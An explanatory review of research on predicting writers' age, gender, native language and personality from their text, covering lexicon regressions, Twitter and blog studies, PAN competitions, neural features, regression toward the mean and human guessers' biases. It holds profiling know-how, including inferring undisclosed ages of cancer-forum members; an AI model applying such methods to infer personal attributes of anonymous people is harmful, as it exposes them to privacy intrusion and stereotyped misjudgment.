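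The wider spread of ages explains the jump better than the amount of data, to which Nguyen, Smith and Rosé attributed it. In *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (2011), Bland and Altman divided measurements of body mass index and waist size, which had a correlation of 0.82, into four ranges of body mass index. The correlation was lower within every range, because when people differ less, there is less variation to explain. In simulated data from their *Applying the Right Statistics* (2003), a correlation of 0.86 fell to about 0.6 in both the lower and the upper part of the range.

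The same effect probably explains part of the low correlation on the forum, where most people were of similar age. The researchers list it as a likely cause, along with noisy text and the small number of training texts.

The joint model's predictions correlated much more strongly with age on the calls (0.742) than on the forum (0.535), though its mean absolute error was slightly higher on the calls (6.84 years against 6.55). The model was still more successful on the calls, since callers' ages vary more and it removed a larger share of the error that guessing would produce.

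Hong and colleagues later got much worse results with the same three corpora. A plain lasso regression on the combined data gave a correlation of 0.608 and an MAE of 12.05 years, and adding a predicted age band as a feature improved these to 0.701 and 10.32 years. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2011, because Hong and colleagues removed common words, added copies of texts from rare age groups and used a different test set. Still, a gap this large suggests that the good results in 2011 depended on how the researchers prepared the data and fitted the model.

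### The strongest weights

The table lists some of the features with the largest weights in the joint model.

| Weights | Features of younger people | Features of older people |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | "like", words about school, "just", anger words, "mom" | "years", determiners, "granddaughter", "grandchildren", "had" |
| Blogs | "you", "went", "fun", "school" | words about jobs, "son", "kids", "wife" |
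| Calls | "actually", "mean", "everyone", "definitely" | "well", number of words spoken, "retired" |
| Forum | emoticons, "young", "history", "mom" | determiners, modal verb plus verb, negations |

The paper does not state the features' units, so readers cannot convert these weights into years per use. The weights' signs and order are still informative.

Many of the features are what one would expect. People's words for their relatives change as they age, from "mom" to "son" and "daughter" and then to "grandson". Of the 161 grammar patterns with a shared weight, 118 raise the predicted age and 43 lower it. On the calls, older people talked more.

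The sign of a word's weight can depend on who else is in the corpus. The word "kids" raises the predicted age for a blogger but lowers it for a member of the cancer forum. A blogger who mentions her kids is probably older than the many teenagers in the blog corpus, while a cancer patient with kids is probably younger than most other patients.

In the joint model's lists, "well" has the largest positive weight and "like" has the largest negative weight. Garera and Yarowsky (2009), in *Modeling Latent Biographic Attributes in Conversational Genres*, had already found both words near the top of their list when they classified Fisher callers by whether they were over 40. The list also included "im forty", "im fifty" and "im thirty". They had left such statements in the transcripts, so part of their accuracy came from people giving their age. The 2011 paper does not mention removing such statements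 either.

Being male has the second-largest negative shared weight because, as explained earlier, men tend to sound older than they are. In the blog data, Argamon and colleagues looked at 316 words that were highly informative about both age and gender. Except for "husband", every word that men used more was also used more by older bloggers, and every word that women used more was also used more by younger ones. Without the writer's gender, a model will therefore tend to overestimate men's ages and underestimate women's. The weight can correct this only if the gender is supplied, and it is often missing for anonymous text.

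### Six people and their predicted ages

The paper prints extracts from six people's texts with the joint model's predictions:

| Person | True age | Predicted age |
|---|---|---|
| Blogger | 17 | 16.5 |
| Caller | 19 | 17.4 |
| Forum member | 19 | 35.5 |
| Blogger | 47 | 34.4 |
| Caller | 73 | 73.3 |
| Forum member | 70 | 71.5 |

The researchers picked these six cases to illustrate the model's strengths and weaknesses, so we can't use the four good predictions to estimate how often the model is right.

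The accurate predictions are for people who write or talk in a way typical of their age. A 17-year-old complains about school, homework and parents, and swears. A 19-year-old caller says "like" and "kinda". A 73-year-old is retired, has six grandchildren and often says "ah".

The model overestimates the age of the 19-year-old with cancer by more than 16 years, even though she writes that she is very young. The researchers point out that her post is more formal than most texts by people her age. The model adds to the error because it counts "young" the same way whether she is describing herself or someone else's daughter, and because the features of youth carry much smaller weights on the forum than in the other corpora. A human reader would have relied far more on her statement that she is very young than on the rest of the post.

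The 47-year-old blogger writes about managers and meetings, which should make him look older, but also about his first Father's Day as a father. The researchers suspect that his many uses of "father" misled the model. A simpler possibility is that the model estimated his stage of life reasonably but got his age wrong, since most men who celebrate a first Father's Day are younger than 47. He was also at the top of the blog corpus's age range, and the model made more large errors at high ages, where it had few examples to learn from.

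### What the study did not test

The researchers had thousands of words from most people and did not measure how accuracy changes with less text. *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* noted that nearly all such studies, including the 2011 study, had used texts of at least 250 words, while a single online comment may have only 20. Shorter texts might push estimates in one direction as well as add random error. This happened in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), where Google's Gemini, a very different kind of model from a linear regression, estimated children's ages from transcripts of their speech. Its average estimate rose from 11.3 years for thirty seconds of speech to 16.2 years for six seconds. The 2011 study also included nobody under 13.

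Gender was the only other personal attribute in the model, and the paper does not give separate errors for men and women. It also does not compare errors by education, region or first language. Some of these comparisons were possible for the callers, because the volunteers had reported their education, occupation and dialect region when they registered, and some were not native speakers of English.

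All the texts date from 2011 or earlier, and the training and test texts come from the same years. The researchers considered the short period an advantage because differences between generations would interfere less with their comparison of the three corpora. But their error figures therefore apply to people writing at the time, and the study cannot show how quickly the weights go out of date.

The paper, which appeared at a workshop on language technology for the humanities and social sciences, does not discuss possible harms, but it does show how researchers can find such information. About 200 forum members had not put their age in their profile, and the researchers worked it out from what they had written about their cancer.

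## Accuracy on other texts and for other attributes

The 2011 models were trained on about 18,000 texts, each one person's writing or speech. Sap and colleagues built their 2014 lexicon with data from four times as many people. They tested it on older writers, on another platform and on smaller amounts of text, and its accuracy varied widely.

### The 2014 Facebook lexicon

The data contained more than 300 million words of status updates from 75,394 Facebook users who had agreed to share them, about 4,000 words per person. All the users were under 65 and had stated their age and gender. Sap and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the frequencies of single words in the updates of 72,874 users. They added 14,006 bloggers from the 2004 blog corpus to the training data for the version they released.

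On 1,000 randomly chosen Facebook users who were not in the training data, the released lexicon's predictions had a correlation of 0.831 with actual age and an MAE of 3.42 years. That error was 44 percent lower than the 6.14 years from guessing the average age of 23 for everyone. Adding two- and three-word phrases raised the correlation only to about 0.85, and the researchers left them out to keep the lexicon simple.

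Most Facebook users in the data were young, so this test provides little evidence about accuracy for older people. The researchers therefore assembled a second sample of 1,520 users, spread almost evenly over the ages from 13 to 60. The MAE doubled to 7.06 years, while the error of the mean baseline nearly doubled, to 11.62 years. The lexicon reduced the baseline error by 39 percent, only slightly less than before, so most of the increase in MAE came from the wider spread of ages.

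The baseline error of 11.62 years must come from guessing the balanced sample's own average age, about 36, for everyone in it. The paper describes the baseline as the average age of the training sample, but guessing that average, 23, would give an error of about 15 years. Someone who applies a lexicon to a new group often doesn't know the group's average age, so this baseline is harder to beat than the one they would face.

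### From Facebook to blogs

Sap and colleagues also built one lexicon from Facebook alone and one from blogs alone, and tested each on writers from the other platform. Each table cell gives the correlation, then the MAE in years.

| Lexicon learned from | Random Facebook users | Age-balanced Facebook users | Bloggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.835; 3.40 | 0.801; 6.94 | 0.710; 5.76 |
| Blogs | 0.664; 4.26 | 0.656; 11.39 | 0.768; 3.63 |
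| Both (released version) | 0.831; 3.42 | 0.795; 7.06 | 0.762; 3.76 |
| Mean baseline | 0; 6.14 | 0; 11.62 | 0; 6.11 |

For bloggers, the Facebook lexicon's predictions still correlate fairly well with actual age (0.710), but their error of 5.76 years is barely better than the baseline of 6.11. The lexicon ranks the bloggers roughly by age without predicting their ages accurately.

A rule of thumb shows how much of that error is avoidable. If a model's predictions have the right average and spread, the share of the baseline error that remains is about √(1 - r²). The rule is exact for root-mean-square error and approximate for the MAE. For the Facebook lexicon on random Facebook users, √(1 - 0.835²) is 0.55, and 0.55 × 6.14 is 3.4 years, which matches the measured error. On blogs, the rule gives 0.70 × 6.11, or 4.3 years. The measured error is about a year and a half higher, so the predictions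 must be too high, too low or wrongly spread. The paper doesn't report which. The shared weights in the 2011 study had a similar fault, and a new intercept would correct some of it here too.

The blog lexicon does even worse on the balanced Facebook sample, where it beats the baseline by only 0.23 years despite a correlation of 0.656. Only 15 percent of the bloggers were over 27, so the lexicon probably predicts that most people are in their teens or twenties. This reduces accuracy little among random Facebook users, whose average age is in that range.

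The released lexicon does well on Facebook and blogs, but it was trained on both. Sap and colleagues suggest that it may also work on other social media, though they could not test its age predictions on Twitter because they had no ages for their Twitter users. The Facebook lexicon's result on blogs is a better guide to how well the released lexicon would do on a platform that was not in its training data.

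### How much text is enough

The researchers then applied the released lexica to fewer and fewer messages from each person. The word counts below are estimates based on the average user, who wrote 205 messages of about 20 words each.

| Messages per person | Approximate words | Age: r | Age: variance explained | Gender: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 0.831 | 69% | 91.9% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.820 | 67% | 90.1% |
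| 20 | 400 | 0.688 | 47% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.454 | 21% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.156 | 2% | 55.4% |

Discarding half of the messages barely reduces the explained variance, but going from 20 messages to 5 reduces it by more than half. With a single message, the age prediction is nearly worthless, and the gender prediction is even worse. Always answering "female" would have been right more often than the lexicon, since 61.7 percent of the test users were women.

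When the text is this short, a single word can determine the prediction, as in the earlier example of a ten-word message about school. Sap and colleagues fitted the weights to large collections of text, and they note that other methods may suit short texts better.

### Age on Twitter

Nguyen and colleagues (2013) predicted the age group, life stage and exact age in years of Dutch Twitter users. AFP's *Age and gender?* (2013) gave their program's margin of error as four years, with smaller errors for younger users than for older ones.

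*TweetGenie* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and Meder, 2014) describes how the researchers then opened the program to the public through a website. Visitors could enter any public Dutch Twitter account, and a linear regression with a ridge penalty predicted the owner's age from the words and word pairs in the 200 most recent tweets. The site made 87,818 predictions in its first week, and visitors supplied the owner's age for about 17,000 accounts. The researchers checked 150 of these answers against the Twitter profiles and judged 135 to be right. The MAE was 6.1 years for those 135 people and 6.2 years for another 50 accounts, drawn at random from everything visitors had entered.

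The error was clearly larger in public use than in the laboratory. The model was essentially the same, but visitors entered more older users than the researchers' representative sample contained. The University of Twente's *Computer guesses age and gender of tweeters* had already described ages above 35 as very difficult to estimate. The paper doesn't give a mean baseline for either group, so part of the increase may only reflect a wider spread of ages, as in the balanced Facebook sample.

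*Predicting age groups of Twitter users based on language and metadata features* (Morgan-Lopez, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a model built in the United States to help find out whether public health campaigns were reaching young people. The researchers searched Twitter for messages such as "Happy 16th Birthday", checked by hand whose birthday it was, and collected up to 200 tweets from each of 3,184 people. Their model computes a weighted sum for each of three age groups (13 to 17, 18 to 24, and 25 or older) and chooses the group with the highest sum.

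They scored the model with F1, which combines the percentage of people placed in a group who belong there with the percentage of the group's members the model places there. Language alone gave an F1 of 72 percent, profile data alone, such as the number of followers, gave 57 percent, and the two together gave 74 percent. Guessing at random in proportion to the size of the groups, a weak baseline, scored 38 percent. The combined model placed 73.7 percent of the test users correctly, but always choosing the largest group, ages 18 to 24, would have been right for 51.5 percent.

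Morgan-Lopez and colleagues also tested a short list of words and phrases that earlier research had found typical of particular ages on Facebook. A model using this list, with weights learned from the tweets, reached an F1 of 67 percent. Many of the words that indicate age are evidently the same on both platforms, though this does not show that weights learned on Facebook would work unchanged on Twitter.

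### The PAN competitions

PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, has tested age prediction since 2013. The organisers give every team the same training texts and run the submitted programs on unseen texts, so the results are easier to compare than those of separate studies. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) describes a deliberately hard round, in which the 22 teams trained their programs on tweets and the organisers tested them on other kinds of writing. The programs had to place each author in one of five age groups, from "18 to 24" to "65 and over".

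The best program placed 59.0 percent of the English-language bloggers in the right age group, against a baseline of 19.2 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is again a weak baseline. Of the 78 bloggers, 32 were aged 35 to 49, which was also the largest group in the training data, so answering "35 to 49" every time would have scored 41.0 percent. Only 8 of the 21 programs that ran on the English blogs did better than that. On 348 people who wrote other social media posts, the best program scored 38.8 percent, and always giving that answer would have scored 29.3 percent.

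Surprisingly, most of the programs trained on tweets in 2016 beat the best score from 2014, when the organisers had used the same English blogs as a test. This may be because the organisers found the bloggers and the Twitter users in the same way, largely through LinkedIn profiles, so the two groups were similar kinds of people. It may also be chance, since with 78 people a score of 59 percent is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction. On Spanish social media posts, the best score fell from 48.9 percent in 2014 to 35.9 percent in 2016.

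The age labels add further noise. Where a LinkedIn profile gave no date of birth, the organisers estimated the person's age group from the year they started their degree. Someone who started university at 35 would have the wrong label, and a program that guessed their age correctly would be marked wrong.

### Neural representations in place of word counts

The 2017 review *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* found that the few studies predicting age in years reported an average correlation of 0.73. Nearly all models until then relied on word counts. Since about 2019, neural language models, which learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text, have given researchers better features.

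A model such as RoBERTa turns each word into a list of 768 numbers that depend on the surrounding words, so "like" gets different numbers as a verb and as a filler word. To describe a person, a program averages these lists over the words in each message and then over the person's messages. The 768 averages replace the word frequencies in the weighted sum, and the rest of the method stays the same.

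This helps a lot when labelled data are scarce. The language model has learned that "grandson" and "granddaughter" are used in similar ways, so a regression trained on texts containing only one of them can still use the other. The disadvantage is that the weights no longer correspond to individual words, so nobody can publish the result as a word list or tell from the weights why a prediction came out high.

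Ganesan, Matero and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP*, tested how few labelled people are enough. They compressed the 768 numbers to 128 and fitted ridge regressions to small samples of the Facebook data. The correlation was 0.65 with 100 training users and 0.73 with 500, which matches the average in the 2017 review. They also tried fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model's weights to the task, but with so few people it did slightly worse than leaving them unchanged.

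These features did not beat the 2014 lexicon at first. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, list a correlation of 0.795 for ridge regression on RoBERTa features and 0.831 for the lexicon. The comparison is uneven because the lexicon was trained on about seven times as many people. Their model, HaRT, did better than both, at 0.868. It processes a person's messages in order and carries a running summary from one block of text to the next. They fine-tuned part of it on 56,930 Facebook users. By the rule of thumb above, going from 0.831 to 0.868 reduces the error by about 11 percent.

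The newest figures are for the blog corpus. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion weights, on text by 15,942 bloggers.

| Method | Correlation on blogs |
|---|---|
| Lasso regression, one corpus (2011) | 0.699 |
| Blog lexicon (2014) | 0.768 |
| Llama features, each post read separately, weighted sum | 0.826 |
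| Llama features, a blogger's posts read together, weighted sum | 0.853 |
| The same, after further training on text grouped by author | 0.858 |
| Llama fine-tuned, each post read separately | 0.882 |
| Llama fine-tuned, posts read together | 0.916 |

Newer models have clearly beaten the 2011 and 2014 scores on blogs, as HaRT did the 2014 score on Facebook. The gain is large even without fine-tuning, when only a weighted sum is trained on ages. Longer texts are unlikely to explain it, since half of the bloggers in the 2026 study had written fewer than 1,189 words, while the 2014 study excluded anyone with fewer than 1,000. The 2026 study doesn't report errors in years, but if its bloggers' ages were spread like those in the 2014 test, its correlation of 0.916 would mean an MAE of roughly 2.5 years, compared with 3.63 for the blog lexicon.

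The gaps in the corpus's age range still make high correlations easier to reach, so we should expect a correlation below 0.916 for bloggers of all ages. The gain also depends on training with labelled ages. When a version of the same Llama model was simply asked for each blogger's age, its answers reached a correlation of only 0.145.

For conversation, Tang (2025) also used a linear classifier on text representations and reached 73 percent accuracy over five age groups. Handcrafted measures of vocabulary, grammar and conversational behaviour reached at most 62 percent, and adding them to the text representations lowered the best accuracy to 71 percent.

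### From a number to a yes or no

The same kind of weighted sum can predict attributes that are not numbers. For gender, Sap and colleagues compute the sum as they do for age, then predict "female" if it is zero or more and "male" if it is below zero. For example, an invented model might have an intercept of -0.2, a weight of +0.10 for "love" and a weight of -0.15 for "game", both per use in 1,000 words. Someone who uses "love" 6 times and "game" once scores -0.2 + 0.6 - 0.15 = 0.25, so the model predicts "female". Someone who uses "love" once and "game" 4 times scores -0.7, so it predicts "male".

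The weights are also fitted differently, because there is no age to subtract the prediction from. Sap and colleagues used a support vector machine, which is fitted to put the two groups' scores on opposite sides of zero with as wide a gap as possible. TweetGenie used logistic regression, which converts the score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). In the example, the probability of being female is 56 percent for the first person and 33 percent for the second. These probabilities help distinguish confident predictions from those close to chance.

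The 2014 gender lexicon correctly classified 91.9 percent of random Facebook users, compared with 61.7 percent for always answering "female". It was right for 90.0 percent on Twitter and 82.0 percent on blogs, where always giving the more common answer would have been right for about half. A lexicon trained on Facebook alone was less accurate on the other platforms, at 85.6 percent on Twitter and 77.4 percent on blogs. It still stayed well above the baseline, while the age lexicon barely beat its baseline on blogs. Gender classification depends only on whether a score is above or below zero, so errors in the score's size matter less.

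Accuracy varies widely across other tests of gender prediction. TweetGenie was right for 94 percent of the people with reliable feedback but for 82 percent of the 50 accounts drawn at random. In the 2016 PAN competition, where half of the authors were women, the best program reached 75.6 percent on English blogs and 55.7 percent on social media posts. All these data sets record gender only as male or female, so the scores don't measure accuracy for anyone else.

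Short texts can be more useful than the Facebook experiment suggests. Ganesan and colleagues also predicted gender from essays by 11-year-old British children, which averaged fewer than 200 words. With RoBERTa features and 500 training essays, the F1 was 0.86, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Here the training and test texts were equally short and of the same kind.

### Native language and personality

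People who write in a second language often carry over habits from their first. A Spanish speaker may write "I have 20 years" because Spanish expresses age that way. Programs can use such patterns to identify a writer's native language by computing one weighted sum for each candidate language. In tests on English texts by people with 11 native languages, the best programs are right more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for random guessing. Short sequences of letters seem to be the most useful single kind of feature, probably because they pick up spelling mistakes and word endings as well as whole words. Most of these texts were written by language learners, and the native languages of fluent writers may be harder to identify.

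Personality is much harder to predict than age. Researchers usually take the label from a questionnaire, which gives somewhat different results each time a person fills it in. They therefore often report a corrected correlation, which estimates what the correlation would be if both measurements were perfectly reliable:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the prediction)

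Ganesan and colleagues set the two reliabilities at 0.70 and 0.77, so the correction raises every correlation by about 36 percent. Even so, with 500 training users they reached corrected correlations of only 0.38 for openness to new ideas and 0.35 for extraversion. HaRT later reached 0.62 for openness. With the same reliabilities, that corresponds to an uncorrected correlation of about 0.45, which accounts for a fifth of the variance in people's questionnaire scores, compared with none if everyone were given the average score.

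Better features have helped less with psychological traits than with age. In *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022), switching from older features to RoBERTa features on Facebook text raised accuracy, measured as a correlation, from 0.26 to 0.29 for life satisfaction and from 0.31 to 0.33 for stress, but lowered it from 0.39 to 0.36 for depression.

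### The scores side by side

| Attribute and data | Text per person | Method | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, random Facebook users (2014) | about 4,000 words | Word lexicon | MAE 3.42, r 0.831 | MAE 6.14 |
| Age, age-balanced Facebook users (2014) | at least 1,000 words | The same lexicon | MAE 7.06, r 0.795 | MAE 11.62 |
| Age, bloggers (2014) | at least 1,000 words | Lexicon from Facebook only | MAE 5.76, r 0.710 | MAE 6.11 |
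| Age, Dutch Twitter (2014) | 200 tweets | Regression on words and word pairs | MAE 6.1 | not reported |
| Three age groups, Twitter (2017) | up to 200 tweets | Weighted sum per group | F1 72% | F1 38% |
| Five age groups, English blogs (2016) | up to 25 posts | Best PAN program | 59.0% correct | 19.2% random, 41.0% largest group |
| Age, Facebook (2022) | at least 1,000 words | HaRT, fine-tuned | r 0.868 | r 0 |
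| Age, bloggers (2026) | median 1,189 words | Llama, fine-tuned | r 0.916 | r 0 |
| Gender, random Facebook users (2014) | about 4,000 words | Word lexicon | 91.9% correct | 61.7% |
| Native language, 11 languages | one learner's text | Various classifiers | over 80% correct | 9% |
| Openness, Facebook (2022) | many messages | HaRT, fine-tuned | corrected r 0.62 | r 0 |

The scores in different rows can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The first two rows use the same lexicon, and the MAE is twice as high in one only because the people in the row with the higher MAE vary more in age. An F1 of 72 percent over three age groups is not better than an accuracy of 59 percent over five, since five groups leave more room for mistakes. Comparing each score with its baseline doesn't solve the problem, because some baselines are random guesses and others are the best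 constant answer. On the PAN blogs, random guessing scores 19 percent and the best constant answer scores 41 percent.

To compare the accuracy of two methods, researchers have to run both on the same people with the same amount of text. The table of Facebook and blog lexica meets that condition, and so do the five Llama results. The 2014 and 2026 blog scores nearly meet it, since they come from the same corpus but different selections of bloggers. The gap between those scores, 0.768 and 0.916, is probably too wide for the different selections to explain.

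## Which ages are misjudged, and why

The mean absolute error averages over everyone in a test, so it doesn't show whose ages a model misjudges. Models tend to overestimate the ages of young writers and underestimate those of older ones. Part of this pattern comes from least squares itself and would appear with any kind of data, and the rest comes from how language changes with age.

### Shrinkage toward the mean

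Least-squares predictions lie closer to the average age than true ages do. Suppose a least-squares model's predictions have a correlation of 0.742 with true age, as the joint 2011 model's did on telephone calls, and the writers' average age is 40. The model's average prediction is then 56.5 for 70-year-olds and 29 for 20-year-olds.

To see why, write y for a person's true age, ŷ for the predicted age, and e for the part that the prediction misses, so that y = ŷ + e. In a least-squares fit, e is uncorrelated with ŷ. Otherwise, stretching or squeezing all the predictions around their average would reduce the squared errors, and the fit would not have been the best one. The covariance of two quantities (the average product of their distances from their own averages) is therefore

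Cov(ŷ, y) = Cov(ŷ, ŷ) + Cov(ŷ, e) = Var(ŷ)

If we draw a straight line through the predictions plotted against true age, its slope is Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y), which is now Var(ŷ) / Var(y). The squared correlation comes to the same thing:

r² = Cov(ŷ, y)² / (Var(ŷ) × Var(y)) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y)

So for each year of true age, the average prediction moves by r² years. With an average age of μ,

average prediction at age y = μ + r² (y - μ)

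Here r² is 0.55, which gives 40 + 0.55 × 30 = 56.5 for the 70-year-olds and 40 - 0.55 × 20 = 29 for the 20-year-olds. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the same slope and note that researchers often overlook it. A better model shrinks its predictions less:

| Correlation | r² | Average prediction for 20-year-olds | Average prediction for 70-year-olds |
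|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.25 | 35.0 | 47.5 |
| 0.742 | 0.55 | 29.0 | 56.5 |
| 0.831 | 0.69 | 26.2 | 60.7 |
| 0.916 | 0.84 | 23.2 | 65.2 |

The last two correlations come from tests of the 2014 lexicon on Facebook and the fine-tuned Llama model on blogs. Most of the writers in those tests were much younger than 40, so the predicted ages in the table are illustrations, not results.

The formula assumes that the weights are the least-squares weights for the people whose ages the model predicts. A penalty on large weights usually pulls predictions even closer to the average, and a new platform can shift every prediction up or down, as the intercept did in the 2011 study. The formula also assumes that the average prediction rises in a straight line with true age. If the relationship is curved, the figures for particular ages are only approximate. The formula describes averages, and predictions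 for individuals can differ from them, as when the 2011 model predicted an age of 73.3 for a 73-year-old caller.

### An unbiased model that is wrong about the old

Shrinkage occurs even when the model is fitted well. Suppose there are only two kinds of text. Three people, aged 20, 30 and 40, write the first kind, and three others, aged 40, 50 and 60, write the second. The best prediction for each kind is the average age of its writers, which is 30 for the first and 50 for the second. These predictions are right on average for each kind, but they are ten years too high for the 20-year-old and ten years too low for the 60-year-old.

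In Lee and Chen's terms, the predictions are unbiased given the features and biased given the outcome. Someone estimating a writer's age from a text can rely on the predictions being right on average for texts with the same features. But among writers who are actually 60, the predictions are wrong on average.

Lee and Chen propose a regression that forces the slope to be 1. For a linear model, this is the same as dividing each prediction's distance from the average by r², so a prediction of 56.5 becomes 70. This makes the error for individuals larger overall. In the six-person example, r² is 0.6 and the two predictions become 23.3 and 56.7. The oldest and youngest are then off by 3.3 years, but both 40-year-olds are off by 16.7 years instead of 10. In general, the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of 1/r, which is a 35 percent increase when r is 0.742. The correction is useful to researchers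 who use predicted ages in further statistics, but it is a bad idea for guessing one person's age.

Whether a model overestimates or underestimates a person's age depends on the ages of the people in its training data. The 2014 lexicon was built from Facebook users with an average age of 23, so the formula gives an average prediction of about 35 for 40-year-olds. A model fitted to people with an average age of 50 would overestimate a 40-year-old's age.

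Shrinkage is easy to mistake for a real effect. *A word of caution on the regression to the mean phenomenon* discusses a study of programs that estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. The programs underestimated age by more in people with an average age of 101 than in a general sample with an average age of 56. The very old may have aged slowly, but shrinkage would produce a gap in the same direction even if they had not.

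### Why 40 and 50 look alike

According to the formula, the error is as large for a person 20 years above the average age as for a person 20 years below it. But in real tests, the errors are larger for older people, because language changes much faster in people's teens than in their forties. Nguyen and colleagues found that the features they studied in Dutch Twitter data changed little after about age 30.

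The usual explanation is workplace pressure to use standard language, which is strongest between about 30 and 55. Retired people use more non-standard forms again, so a model could underestimate some of their ages, but the Dutch data included too few retired users to check this.

Older writers are also scarce in most training data, which makes the flattening worse. Suppose 100 people write in the same standard, adult way, and 60 of them are 30 years old, 25 are 40, 10 are 50 and 5 are 60. The best prediction for all of them is their average age, 36. That is 6 years too high for the 30-year-olds and 24 years too low for the 60-year-olds.

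With 25 people aged 30 and 25 aged 60, the best prediction would be 45, which is 15 years off for both groups. If their texts are alike, recruiting more older writers only moves error from the older group to the younger one. In practice it should help somewhat more, because a model trained on more older writers can learn better weights for rare words such as "retired" and "grandson".

### Thousands of players guess

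The TweetGenie website also offered a game in which visitors guessed the age and gender of Dutch Twitter users. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) analysed 41,989 guesses about 200 users, or about 210 per user. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets with the names changed. They learned the right answer after each guess but did not get better with practice.

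| Who guessed | Age: MAE | Age: r | Gender: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players combined | 4.84 | 0.866 | 84% |
| Individual players with at least 7 guesses | 5.75 | not reported | 71% |
| Regression on single words | 6.15 | 0.812 | 69% |

For the combined score, the researchers averaged the age guesses and took the majority vote on gender. The group's 2013 study found that a program did better than people. In this study, the program did slightly worse than people, and the researchers point to the small number of tweets, which makes the task harder for a model that counts words.

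The players overestimated the ages of the youngest users and underestimated the ages of everyone from the late twenties on, with larger underestimates for older users. They also disagreed more about older users' ages. Only 32 of the 200 users were 40 or over, while 121 were under 20.

The players' guesses were even more compressed than least-squares predictions would be. The correlations in the paper imply that the average guess rose by only about half a year for each year of true age, whereas least-squares predictions with the same correlation of 0.866 would rise by 0.75 years. Stretching the guesses away from their average would therefore have made them more accurate.

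The players' majority guess was wrong about the gender of 32 of the 200 users, or 16 percent, and the program was also wrong about 21 of those 32. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, we would expect about 10 in common, so the players and the program probably relied on many of the same misleading cues. One 16-year-old boy filled his tweets with hearts and "loveyou", and 77 percent of players took him for a girl. He mostly talked to female friends on Twitter, and the researchers suggest that he had adapted his style to theirs.

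### Social age and the limit on accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from such cases that people use language to present themselves as a certain kind of person, and that they do so differently with different people. On this view, a text expresses a social identity, which may not match the writer's date of birth or sex.

Penelope Eckert distinguishes three kinds of age. Chronological age is the number of years since birth, biological age is physical maturity, and social age depends on life events such as leaving school or having a child. A model learns from chronological ages, but much of what it finds in the text reflects social age. TIME reported that the Dutch program judged one 24-year-old to be 17 because they tweeted like a teenager. The 2011 model may have made a similar mistake with the 47-year-old who was celebrating his first Father's Day. These people write like people of another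 age, so a better estimate of how each age group typically writes will not fix the error.

The best possible prediction from a text is the average age of everyone who would write such a text, and the spread of ages in that group sets the smallest possible error. If new fathers of 27 and 47 write alike, no model can tell them apart by their words. Longer texts reduce this minimum error, because fewer people share all the habits that show up in 4,000 words than share those in 20 tweets.

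The study doesn't establish where the limit is. It treats the crowd's 84 percent accuracy on gender as a sign of how hard the task is, while accepting that a program might do better. The lexicon by Sap and colleagues did better, with about 90 percent on Twitter and 92 percent on Facebook, though it was tested on different people and, at least on Facebook, with far more text. So the crowd may have misjudged some of the remaining 16 percent because it saw too few of their tweets. Some facts, such as the year people finished school, also point to a birth year however they present themselves.

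Other kinds of data may help where text is not enough to predict age. *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users’ Age based on What They Follow* (2016) treats social age as a general problem for methods based on words. It instead predicts age from the accounts a person follows, though social age presumably affects those choices too.

### How people's mistakes differ from a model's

Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, examined more closely what misleads readers. They recruited 826 Twitter users who had given their year of birth in a survey and paid nine people to guess each user's age from 20 tweets.

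A single reader's guess was off by 7.31 years on average, not much better than the 8.61 years from guessing the average age for everyone. Averaging the nine guesses cut the error to 6.05 years and raised the correlation from 0.416 to 0.631, with almost no gain after the fourth guess. Averaging cancels readers' random mistakes but leaves the ones they share. Even after averaging, the error rose steeply with the user's age (correlation 0.824).

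The researchers compared how strongly each topic correlated with guessed age and with true age to find the common mistakes. Most of the readers' stereotypes were correct, but readers relied on them too much. Users who tweeted about politics and business were older on average, though by less than the readers assumed. The topic of golf had a correlation of 0.278 with guessed age but only 0.085 with true age, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in this sample. Readers also took angry words as a sign of youth, although anger was unrelated to age.

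A regression is less prone to this kind of exaggeration because it sets each word's weight by how much the word reduces the error in the training data. The researchers had too few users of known age to compare readers with a model on age, so they compared them on gender, with 2,607 users. The readers' majority vote was right for 85.8 percent of users, and a word-count model was right for 82.9 percent. Readers more often mistook men for women, while the model more often mistook women for men. A simple combination of the two was right for 87.7 percent, so readers and the model must use partly different evidence.

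The researchers then trained one model on the users' true genders and another on the readers' guesses, and tested how well each predicted the true genders of other people. The first was right for 85.3 percent of them and the second for 83.4 percent. Although the second model was only slightly less accurate, it made the readers' typical mistake of classifying men as women more often than the readers had. Men it misclassified as women made up 9.9 percent of the test users, compared with 7.9 percent for the readers on their own set of users. This is direct evidence for the risk, described earlier, that a model will learn an annotator's stereotypes.

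Readers' own ages also affect their guesses. *Analyzing crowdsourced assessment of user traits through Twitter posts* (Flekova, Giorgi and colleagues, 2015) found that readers leaned towards their own age group when they were unsure. Readers in their thirties were the most accurate but the least confident, while those aged 18 to 22 and those over 40 were the most confident and the least accurate.

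### Gender, topic and audience

Sometimes a word predicts age only because both are linked to something else, such as the writer's job. This is called confounding. It does no harm as long as the link holds, but it causes errors for people who don't fit the pattern, like the teacher in the earlier example who wrote about school. Gender can also be a confounder.

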